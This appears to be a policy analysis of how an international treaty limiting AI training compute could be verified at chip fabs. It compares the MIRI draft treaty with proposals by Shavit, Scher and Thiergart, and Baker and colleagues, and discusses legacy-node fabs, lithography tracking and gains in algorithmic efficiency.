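Watching what leaves a chip factory would not be enough to establish what it makes. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile factories and X-ray some of them. The MIRI draft cites this as a precedent but notes that a chip's function is hard to judge from its appearance. The draft suggests that current AI chips would stand out because of their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An M40-type chip has neither,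 so an inspector would have to examine its design or test it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation of an agreement, but a state that never joined has broken no promise by keeping inspectors out. The MIRI draft would deny such states chips and chipmaking machines, apply sanctions if necessary, and allow members to disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence.

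Those threats would have less effect on a state that made its own machines and parts. Good information also does not guarantee that a state can be stopped. Inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but diplomacy failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

### Which fabs an agreement would cover

The fabs that make today's best AI chips are the easiest to monitor. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips at 14nm or finer in 2023, and thought it might be fairly straightforward to count the advanced AI chips they made, but his list would not have included a 28nm fab.

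The MIRI draft goes further and defines advanced chips as those made at 28nm or finer. It treats AI chips as a subset of these, so as written, an accelerator made at 90nm would not count as an AI chip, however many a state made. In two to five days, a full-sized 90nm fab could make enough M40-type chips for a year-long training run of 10^24 operations, which is the draft's limit. Together the chips would draw about 16 megawatts. The drafters say that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely, and the treaty's technical body could propose changing the definition, so the gap looks fixable. But it matters for Dholera, which is due to start mainly at 90nm, and for Russia's fabs, which may never get much beyond that.

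Covering older processes would raise the number of fabs to monitor from about two dozen to several hundred. This may still be practical, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to the draft. Most old fabs would need only light checks, such as a review of their masks and customers. Persuading their owners might be harder than finding enough inspectors, because makers of car and power chips would have to show trade secrets to outsiders for the sake of a treaty about AI.

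### How long fabs will stay easy to monitor

The main proposals agree that chip production is concentrated today. They differ in what they expect that concentration to achieve and for how long.

| Proposal | What is concentrated | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Fewer than two dozen fabs at 14nm or finer | No date given, but other countries must be able to detect each new fab |
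| Scher and Thiergart | Fewer than 20 fabs, with EUV machines that monitors can track | "For years", unless other ways of making chips become viable |
| MIRI draft | Two or three plants for the 5nm node behind most AI chips, and two or three HBM makers | No date given, but bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed |
| Baker and colleagues | AI hardware that export controls and energy policy could keep in cooperative states | Not indefinitely, for any fixed limit on computing power |

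Fabs are arguably the best place to monitor, because a new leading-edge supply chain would be slow and conspicuous to build. The MIRI draft calls the existing chain relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, but acknowledges that China is building its own. It estimates that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Rapidus's experience supports this estimate, since it needs at least six years even with IBM's process and generous public funding.

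Baker and colleagues are less optimistic because they worry that chips are becoming more numerous and powerful while AI algorithms need less computing power, which makes any fixed limit easier to break. They don't predict that fabs will spread. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI and give society time to prepare before others catch up. Rules on chip manufacturing could buy more time, but they consider this costly.

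If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a year-long training run that needs 80,000 H100s today would need only about 1,000 four years from now. A 28nm fab making M40-type cards could produce the equivalent of those 1,000 H100s in two days, and a 90nm fab of the same size could do so in three to nine weeks. More existing fabs would therefore matter to the treaty, even if nobody built a new one.

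The MIRI draft tries to keep old fabs from becoming more useful for AI by restricting research on AI algorithms and on making better AI chips, and by allowing a cap on yearly chip production. That could slow the trend among members, but states outside the treaty could continue the research. If they published it, old fabs everywhere would become more useful.

Both views can be right, because they concern different chips. Tracking EUV machines and HBM should work well for as long as frontier chips depend on them, probably into the 2030s, but it would not help with 28nm chips, which need neither. For those, monitors would have to track immersion scanners. When Shavit suggested finding new fabs through the supply of lithography equipment, ASML and Nikon made essentially all the world's immersion scanners. China has since begun producing its own, so a complete count now needs cooperation from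 China as well as the Netherlands and Japan. Governments that want a reliable inventory would do better to start it while most of the machines still come from one company, whose engineers know where they are.
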